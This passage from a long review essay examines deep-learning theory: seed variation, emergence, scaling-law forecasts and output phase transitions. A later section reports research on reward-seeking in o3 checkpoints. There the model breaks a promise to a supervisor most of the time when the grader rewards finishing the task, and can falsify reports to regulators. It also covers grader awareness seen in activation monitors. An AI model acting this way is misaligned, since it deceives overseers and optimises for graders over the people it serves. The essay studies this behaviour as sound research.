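The theories also assume a single objective, whereas a language model's objective changes between training stages. In principle, the equations of dynamical mean-field theory can handle a change of loss partway through training, because each neuron's state depends on the sum of all its past updates. But the equations for fine-tuning would have to include the entire history of pretraining. Fine-tuning starts from weights that contain everything the model has learned, rather than the independent random weights at the start of pretraining, which a theory can describe by their spread alone.

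Reinforcement learning adds a second problem, because the training data depend on the policy. Phenomenological theories deal with both problems by using measurements of the starting model, but they don't explain how pretraining produced that model.

### Variation between runs

A theory of averages describes an individual run only if training is self-averaging, meaning that one large network behaves like the average over many. For the loss, this seems to be roughly true. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The runs at each size used different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the text. Accuracy on standard tests was generally consistent across seeds. Only two runs were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and they were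 also the only two with loss spikes.

The individual answers were much less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two models always give the same answer and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 steps, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there for the remaining 133,000 steps. On questions with four equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 means two models agree about 63 percent of the time. So a theory could correctly predict the accuracy of every run without predicting which questions a given run would get right.

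For some skills, even the accuracy differs greatly between runs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the distribution of results had two peaks, one from runs that had learned a method that worked for longer numbers and one from runs that had failed almost completely.

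These two peaks can make steady progress look like a sudden breakthrough. If the share of successful runs rises from 40 to 60 percent as models grow, the most common result switches from failure to success, although the probability has changed only modestly. In the addition experiment, the share of successful runs and their average accuracy both rose fairly smoothly with size, except for an abrupt change at a minimum size, below which no run succeeded.

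Zhao and colleagues also measured the highest loss on any one token of the answer, because accuracy could create the two peaks artificially, since a single wrong digit makes an answer wrong. This loss varies continuously, and the results still fell into two groups.

They found the same pattern in a pretrained language model with half a billion weights. They replaced its last attention layer and its output weights with random ones, 80 times over, and trained each copy on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. When 10 percent of the mixture was MMLU, some copies scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format, while the rest scored 25 percent or more. This split wasn't visible in the training loss, whose distribution across the copies had a single smooth peak. The copies shared most of their initial weights, so the experiment doesn't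 show how much full pretraining runs would differ.

Larger models were often more consistent. With the same 10 percent mixture, all copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights learned the format. Baherwani and colleagues tested the PolyPythias models on continuing a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned to do it, but at both 160 million and 410 million weights, the models from all ten seeds did. If every skill followed this pattern, self-averaging would set in at a larger model size for skills than for the loss.

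A test of grammar had the opposite result. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules. One rule depends on the structure of the sentence, as in English, and the other only on the order of the words. The models were then scored on how often they followed the English rule on sentences where the two rules give different answers. Models with three layers scored around 70 percent because they followed neither rule consistently. Models with six layers applied one rule consistently, but the seed determined which, so most runs scored 100 percent and some scored zero. If 70 percent of runs score 100 percent and the rest score zero, the average is also 70 percent, even though no run scores near that.

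In the PolyPythias runs that learned to continue a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, and the timing of the jump differed for each seed. Averaging over the seeds would produce a gradual rise that no run followed. Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps to attention. When they copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that had the skill into the previous one, they recovered most of the improvement. When a skill depends on so few heads, random differences cancel much less than mean-field theory assumes.

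The most extreme differences come from an informal experiment with reinforcement learning. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained Qwen3.5-2B, a chat model with 2 billion weights, on 2,400 prompts that were mostly about the model itself. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. Zhong worded the request for a reward in two ways and ran 30 seeds with each. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models all differed somewhat. Some claimed to have feelings like a human's, one type sounded like a Party loyalist, and others wrote strings of hyphenated words or praised their own answers as worthy of full marks.

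With the same wording, the runs could differ only through chance, mainly in which responses the model sampled. Geodesic's toy model shows how reinforcement can amplify such chance differences. But Zhong calls the work a toy project and did not test most of the design choices. The experiment also has a feedback loop that ordinary training lacks, because every update changes the judge as well as the policy. It shows that 60 runs can diverge when nothing outside the model fixes the reward, but not how far they would diverge with a fixed grader.

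### The Discretization Hypothesis

Simon and colleagues acknowledge many of these gaps but still expect a scientific theory of deep learning. In their programme, learning mechanics, they seek a mathematical theory that starts from the update rule, describes training through large-scale averages, and makes predictions that experiments can refute. They prefer accurate predictions of typical behaviour to worst-case guarantees. As evidence that such a theory is emerging, they cite solvable models, infinite limits, empirical laws, progress in understanding hyperparameters, and similarities between networks trained in different ways. They also want to specify where the theory fails, and expect this to include many small or handcrafted networks.

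The use of infinite limits depends on the Discretization Hypothesis, the belief that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. Similarly, weather forecasts approximate a continuous atmosphere by solving its equations on a grid of points, and a finer grid reduces the error but takes more computation. Under the hypothesis, a network's width and depth determine how fine the grid is. Adding neurons or layers then brings the network closer to the infinite limit, and the only reason to use a smaller network is to save data, time, memory or computation.

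The hypothesis would be false if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could provide, but such a benefit is difficult to demonstrate. For example, short key and query vectors keep attention heads from becoming identical under μP. A model with infinitely many such heads has the same benefit, so this benefit doesn't count against the hypothesis.

Another possible counterexample comes from Zhao and colleagues, who trained small transformers on a counting task. Over some range of widths, wider networks had lower average accuracy because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs did not get worse. This is a disadvantage of width, but one synthetic task can't show that narrower networks are better in general.

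Simon and colleagues admit that nobody has made the hypothesis precise. Its main weakness is that it doesn't specify which infinite network it refers to. The limit depends on whether the scaling is 1/depth or 1/√depth, and on the ratio of data to width. Simon and colleagues say it isn't yet clear which of the depth limits is more important. If a prediction from one limit fails, a defender can always propose another. The hypothesis would be sharper if it specified the limit in advance and how quickly networks approach it as they grow.

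A finer grid normally brings a calculation closer to a single solution, but the grammar models differed more between seeds as they grew. The hypothesis could still hold if the infinite network is itself random, in which case a theory would predict the probability of each outcome. Such a theory would be useful, but a developer who can do only one large run couldn't use it to determine which outcome that run will have.

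There is also evidence that different networks converge. Simon and colleagues cite image generators with different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. They also cite studies in which different networks' internal representations became more alike as the networks grew and improved, though this depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. In the PolyPythias runs, too, the representations of grammar and meaning remained similar across seeds. Runs can evidently be similar in many ways internally and still disagree on many individual answers.

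### Are the solved models too primitive?

Simon and colleagues also respond to the objection that the systems that theorists understand are far too primitive for us to learn much about language models from them. They agree that a theory of a whole language model will be hard to build and take a long time, but argue that theories of separate parts are already useful. Their examples are scaling laws, rules for transferring hyperparameters, optimizers with a theoretical motivation, and methods that use the neural tangent kernel to trace a model's output back to particular training examples. They compare this to fluid flow. Calculating turbulent flow in a pipe is extremely difficult, but engineers can predict whether the flow will be turbulent from the Reynolds number, which combines the pipe's diameter with the fluid's speed, density and viscosity.

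They also argue that finding the right basic objects helps neighbouring fields ask better questions, as the discovery of atoms did. Dmitry and Lauren make a similar case for interpretability research, which tries to explain the internal workings of trained networks. Any explanation of a mechanism compares the real network with an idealized one, so researchers need idealized models they understand. Mean-field theory can supply some of them, such as the waves that networks use for modular addition. Dmitry and Lauren expect it to work best for shallow mechanisms, including those inside deep networks, and to be less useful for computations that take many successive steps.

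The reply works well for hyperparameters, where a theory of simplified networks gave engineers rules that save much computation. Support from the other examples is more mixed. Researchers found scaling laws by measuring real language models, so the laws' success doesn't show that the solved models are realistic. A theory's usefulness also doesn't prove that its explanation is correct, since μP's rules work over long runs for reasons that its derivation seems to leave out.

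The reply is weakest for abilities that depend on several components working together. Baherwani and colleagues found that continuing a repeated sequence takes at least two attention heads, one that attends to the previous token and one that copies. A theory that describes each head correctly still has to explain when the two start to work together, which depended on the seed in the PolyPythias runs. Solved models might eventually explain this, but they would need to include several interacting heads and predict the distribution of starting times as well as the average. Baherwani and colleagues' parity task would be a reasonable place to start, because the right attention pattern is known exactly and different seeds learn the outputs in different orders.

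## From loss to behaviour, and what outputs can reveal

A language model's loss is an average over all the tokens in a large body of text, so it may barely change even when the loss on the few tokens that depend on a particular ability changes a lot. Suppose the answers to sums make up one token in 10,000, and training lowers the loss on those tokens from 2 to 0.1. The typical probability of the right token rises from 14 to 90 percent, but the overall loss falls by only 0.00019. The best laws for the loss curve have errors of 0.1 to 0.2 percent, or roughly 0.003 to 0.005 for a loss of 2.7. Because these errors are much larger than the fall, a forecast could be as accurate as any so far without showing that the model had learned to add.

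The pretraining loss also does not capture the effects of later training, such as Beam's habit of asking unnecessary questions. As *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out, instruction tuning and training on human preferences can shift task scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute.

### Gradual progress that looks sudden

A test score that counts only fully correct answers can stay near zero for a long time and then jump, even when the loss on the relevant tokens falls smoothly. If each token of an answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, an answer of n tokens is fully correct with probability pⁿ. For ten tokens, raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 and then to 0.95 raises the share of correct answers from 0.11 to 0.35 and then to 0.60. For 100 tokens, the share is still below 0.01 when p is 0.95, but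 it is 0.37 when p is 0.99.

This arithmetic was central to a dispute over what such jumps mean. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Extrapolating the scores of smaller models therefore cannot, alone, predict an emergent ability. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. The same responses can show sudden improvement under one metric and gradual improvement under another. On addition problems, for example, larger models got more and more of the digits right, according to Quanta Magazine's account of the work.

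Other researchers objected that changing the metric doesn't remove every jump. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task in which each level of difficulty requires a transformer to have a minimum number of layers. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but leave others, such as the split between successful and failed runs. That split also appeared in the experiments with 40-digit addition.

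The metric explanation is probably right for many tasks, but per-token accuracy p can improve gradually and still be too hard to forecast with the precision that matters. Users care whether the whole answer is right, and a small error in forecasting p produces a large error in forecasting the success rate for whole answers. If a developer predicts p = 0.98 for a 100-token answer and the true value is 0.99, the predicted success rate is 13 percent and the actual one is 37 percent.

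### Predicting task scores from loss

Some researchers have found a very close link between loss and test scores. In *ShapleyLaw* (2026), the correlation between pretraining loss and accuracy was between −0.91 and −0.997 on each of six English tasks, and the formula

accuracy = a·e^(−loss) + b

fitted the results well. With only six tasks, it is hard to tell how typical they are.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with the loss on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores rose and then fell, jumped abruptly, got worse as the loss fell, were very noisy, or showed no trend.

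The choice of validation text, which is used to measure the loss, could even reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a set of conversational questions. At a given loss, the RedPajama models did better when the validation text came from C4, but the C4 models did better when it was code in 100 programming languages. The experimental setup also mattered. In one study, scores on a commonsense test rose and fell as the loss changed, but in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices, they followed a clean law.

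These findings are easier to reconcile if the training data is held fixed. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models trained on the same mixture of text have similar abilities when they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size, length of training or architecture. Each task then has its own curve relating performance to loss. But some of the curves are noisy or change direction, and a different mixture of text gives different curves. A developer who knows what loss a future model will reach can predict its performance on a task only if they also know the shape of that task's curve at that loss.

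One response is to replace the formula with a neural network. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes one that extrapolates a model's accuracy from the model's earlier accuracies and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for a logistic law. It uses the losses on individual tokens partly because averaging them throws away information, as in the example of the sums. However, the network doesn't provide a compact relationship that a theorist could try to derive.

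van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, kept a formula and added a second variable. Their problem was that small models score close to zero on hard tests, which leaves nothing to extrapolate. They therefore gave the models help and measured how accuracy rose with the amount of help, H. One method shows the model the first part of a worked solution. Another shows the whole solution with some of the words masked. A third adds the scores that a stronger model gives each possible next token, multiplied by H, to the model's own. At H = 0 the test is the original one.

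They tested this on the Delphi models, a series that spans compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ arithmetic operations, using school mathematics problems. Without help, the models scored near zero up to a budget of about 10²². With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ upwards scored above 7 percent, so the range with a usable signal began at about a thousandth of the compute. Accuracy then followed a single law:

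accuracy = max( F, B + (A − B) · S(b₁C + b₂H + b₃) )

Here C is the logarithm of compute, S is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, F is a floor, and the other letters are fitted constants. Because C and H enter only as a weighted sum, a given amount of extra help has the same effect as a certain increase in scale.

Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the law to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, using the stronger model's scores as the help. They then set H to zero and predicted the accuracy of the largest model. The prediction was within 3 percentage points of the actual accuracy, 25.9 percent, while the prediction from a standard law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard law. They left out cases in which every model scored zero or every model already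 scored above zero, so the comparison covers the situations where a standard law has most trouble.

This is strong evidence that at least some abilities that seem to appear suddenly grow predictably below the level the test can detect. The law is phenomenological, because nothing in the update rule explains why help and scale should be interchangeable. It also requires a correct solution or a stronger model to provide the help. That works for abilities, but the equivalent is unclear for a habit such as flattery, where the question is how often a model does something it can already do.

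### Looking for transitions in the responses

A test score detects only the changes that its designer thought of. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, adapted a method from physics that needs no score. They vary one quantity, such as the training step, and compare the probabilities of all possible responses on either side of each value. If p(x) is the average probability of response x just before that value and q(x) is its average probability just after, their main measure is equivalent to

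D = ½ Σ_x (p(x) − q(x))² / (p(x) + q(x))

D is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have no response in common. If a model goes from answering "yes" 90 percent of the time to 10 percent, D is 0.64. A change from 50 to 60 percent gives only 0.01. A peak in D marks a possible transition.

Summing over every possible text is impossible, but Arnold and colleagues could estimate D from a sample of responses because the probability of each response is the product of its token probabilities.

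They first tried it on the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?" with different whole numbers in place of T. For two chat models, D had a clear peak at 42, where the right answer changes. For the base models, which had no chat training, D was flat. D also peaked between 2020 and 2021 when the Pythia models were prompted with just a number, because the program that splits text into tokens uses one token for numbers just below 2021 and two from 2021 on. This peak reflected a real change in the models' output, but not in anything one would call understanding.

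Arnold and colleagues also compared Pythia checkpoints taken 1,000 training steps apart. The responses changed fastest at the start of training, and the rate of change peaked again around step 80,000, when the weights of one attention layer were also changing quickly. Arnold and colleagues suggest that these changes may be connected. Different prompts gave peaks at different times, which fits the idea that a model learns different things at different times.

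Three sharp peaks for short prompts, near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000, were misleading because the responses changed at a single checkpoint each time and then returned almost to what they had been. Averaging over six checkpoints on each side made these peaks much weaker. A short window can therefore make a brief disturbance look like a lasting change, but lengthening it makes a real transition harder to date precisely.

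*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) uses simpler statistics of the text that a small model generates, including how much the number of correct words varies between samples. If correct words appeared independently at a constant rate, the variance of this number would equal its mean. During training, the ratio of variance to mean fell below 1, and several other statistics changed abruptly as it crossed that value. The change was visible on a linear time axis, which matters because a logarithmic axis can make gradual changes late in training look abrupt.

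These methods can find transitions that no one was looking for, but they don't show what changed. A switch from single to double quotation marks could produce as high a peak as a switch from honest to dishonest answers. Someone still has to read the responses and decide which order parameter describes the change.

### The same outputs for different reasons

A deeper limit on what outputs can reveal is that different internal states can produce the same responses in training and different ones elsewhere, as in Geodesic's toy model of motives. For example, a neural network learned to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays partly by recognizing which hospital had taken them. On X-rays from those hospitals, its answers looked as if they came from medical skill.

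Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind won't distinguish them. It affects any theory that describes a model only by its responses during training. For instance, the Price equation gives the same result for two models that produce the same responses for different reasons.

A reward-seeking model, for example, does whatever it believes the grader rewards. It behaves identically to a model that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve capabilities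 and included no safety training.

To change a model's beliefs, they fine-tuned it on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, written as though some claim were true. In one set, OpenAI's grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way of building lists in Python) and users prefer explicit loops. The other set reverses these preferences. They wrote about 4,600 documents for each party's preference. The documents described what the parties wanted but never how an AI model behaved, so that the model had no behaviour to imitate.

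The two preferences have to conflict. In early trials the documents described only one party, and models assumed that the others agreed with it. A model that learned that the grader liked list comprehensions might then use them to please the user. With conflicting preferences, the model has to side with one party. If R₁ is the share of programs with comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users don't, and R₂ is the share when the preferences are reversed, the measure is the gap in log-odds:

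gap = ln( R₁/(1 − R₁) ) − ln( R₂/(1 − R₂) )

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues used three such style choices and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. Each style choice was tested with six pairs of parties in two directions, which made 36 fine-tuned copies of every checkpoint. They scored the copies on 14 sets of programming tasks.

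The average gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints against all three other parties. The average gap changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. This makes it less likely that the later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents, since that should have widened the other gaps too. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

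The honesty results are more striking. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the job without that tool. The table shows how often the earliest and latest of the four checkpoints broke the promise after learning what the grader rewards. In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership.

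| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators.

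Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that they had trained to please either the grader, the users or the leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers think its training had not fully overcome the original model's leaning towards the grader. If so, the method is better at showing how a model's leaning has changed than at showing which party it favours overall.

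In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. The effect did not appear. This doesn't refute the o3 result, because the two models differ in their training data, their reinforcement learning tasks and probably in how long that stage lasted. The methods also differed, since the o3 experiment changed all the model's weights, whereas vigji trained adapters (small sets of added weights). However, adapters had been enough to reveal differences in gpt-oss-120b.

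Together, the two experiments suggest that this kind of training can increase reward-seeking but doesn't always. Finding out when it does would require taking the same measurement on many training runs. Outsiders can't do this for o3 because OpenAI hasn't released the checkpoints.

### What an outsider lacks

Most people who study a commercial language model can only send it prompts and read the responses. Each kind of access they lack prevents them from testing different theories.

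| What is missing | What an outsider therefore can't do |
|---|---|
| Weights and activations | Calculate the kernels of dynamical mean-field theory, measure sharpness, or place the model on a phase diagram of its representations |
| Checkpoints | Fit a loss curve, date a transition, or follow a trait from update to update |
| Training data and rewards | Derive a scaling exponent from the text, or forecast a trait from its covariance with reward |
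| Token probabilities | Calculate the multiplier ω in the Price equation, measure the loss on a given text, or estimate D directly |

Outsiders can't test theories of hyperparameters, because that requires training a series of models. That leaves the average level of a trait in each released version. Outsiders can measure how that level changed between two versions, but can't tell which stage of training changed it or whether the developer intended the change. As a partial remedy for the lack of token probabilities, Arnold and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell two sets of responses apart and using its success to estimate how different they are.

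Researchers can do much more with fully open models. The non-profit institute Ai2 released every stage of its model's development, including the training data, with *Olmo 3* (2025). In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels studied the stage in which a version of this model learned from pairs of better and worse responses. They compared the activations from the two responses in each pair to directions that represent particular values, such as those related to safety. From this comparison alone, they predicted before any training which values would become stronger or weaker, with a rank correlation of 0.74. According to Ai2, the interpretability company Goodfire used the same open data to predict changes in behaviour and trace unwanted ones to individual training examples.

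Neither forecast would have been possible from responses alone. But full access doesn't guarantee an explanation. Engels and Nanda, who work at Google DeepMind and could retrain models on altered data, considered seven hypotheses and still didn't know which examples, or which features of them, allowed Gemini's unwanted traits to survive filtering.

### When another model does the scoring

Quotation marks are easy to count, but most interesting traits need a judge. Researchers usually give this job to another language model, whose mistakes then become part of the measurement. Suppose the judge recognizes a share h of the responses that have the trait and wrongly flags a share m of those that don't. If the true level of the trait is T, the measured level is

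M = m + (h − m)·T

With h = 0.9 and m = 0.05, a trait that doubles from 1 to 2 percent appears to rise from 5.9 to 6.7 percent. The judge gets the direction right but makes a doubling look like an increase of about 14 percent. For traits this rare, most of what the judge flags is a false alarm.

Changing the judge is worse, because a new judge with m = 0.10 would nearly double the measured level with no change in the model. A reader raised this concern about *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, a blog post about how often a model writes that it may be in a test. The reader had found a note in the project's files that warned against comparing scores from different judges, and suspected that a change of judge explained a large jump early in fine-tuning. The post's author replied that the note was out of date and that the same judge had scored every stage.

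A single judge removes that problem, but its error rates could easily still differ between stages, because a base model writes rambling continuations of text and a fine-tuned one writes tidy answers. If the reward in reinforcement learning depends on the judge's score, training also favours responses that exploit its errors, and the measured trait can improve while the real one stays the same. People can check for such errors by scoring a sample from each stage themselves.

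### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues respond to the objection that theories of weights and gradients are too fine-grained to explain what a model does. They argue that researchers can study deep learning at three levels, which correspond to physics, biology and psychology. The physics is learning mechanics, the biology is mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the features and circuits inside a trained network, and the psychology is the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals. They expect science to need all three, with the biology linking the other two.

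The levels complement each other because each can do something the others can't. Physics is quantitative, but human concepts are very hard to express in its terms. Nobody can write a formula that distinguishes cats from dogs from pixel brightness, which is why people train networks to do it. Interpretability can find such concepts inside a network, but it relies heavily on human judgement and has few general laws. Simon and colleagues think mechanics could test interpretability's working assumptions, such as the assumption that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. Mechanics could also explain how circuits form during training, much as evolution explains why organisms have their parts. In return, interpretability gives theorists specific things to explain.

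There is also a case for building a theory of behaviour directly, much as breeders changed animals in predictable ways long before anyone knew about DNA. The most successful forecasts of behaviour so far have taken this approach. Reflection AI's predictions of reward gains and the hinted scaling laws both use scores and probabilities rather than neurons, so they could apply to models with quite different architectures. Apollo Research's framework for the training pressures on a trait is an attempt to generalise this kind of theory. Such theories also deal directly with the quantities that users and regulators care about.

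The identification problem is the main weakness of this approach. A law fitted to behaviour in one set of situations may fail in another if the model had a different reason for behaving that way. Its defenders can answer that experimenters are free to create new situations, as Højmark and colleagues did when they changed what o3 believed about its grader. They identified a difference in motive without examining any neurons, though they needed permission to retrain the model.

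Creating the right situation requires some idea of what to look for, which the lower levels can supply. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of its model Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor that reads activations detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed an internal representation of the grader in another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. A theory of behaviour could use the strength of such a representation as an order parameter, alongside the traits that judges score from the text.
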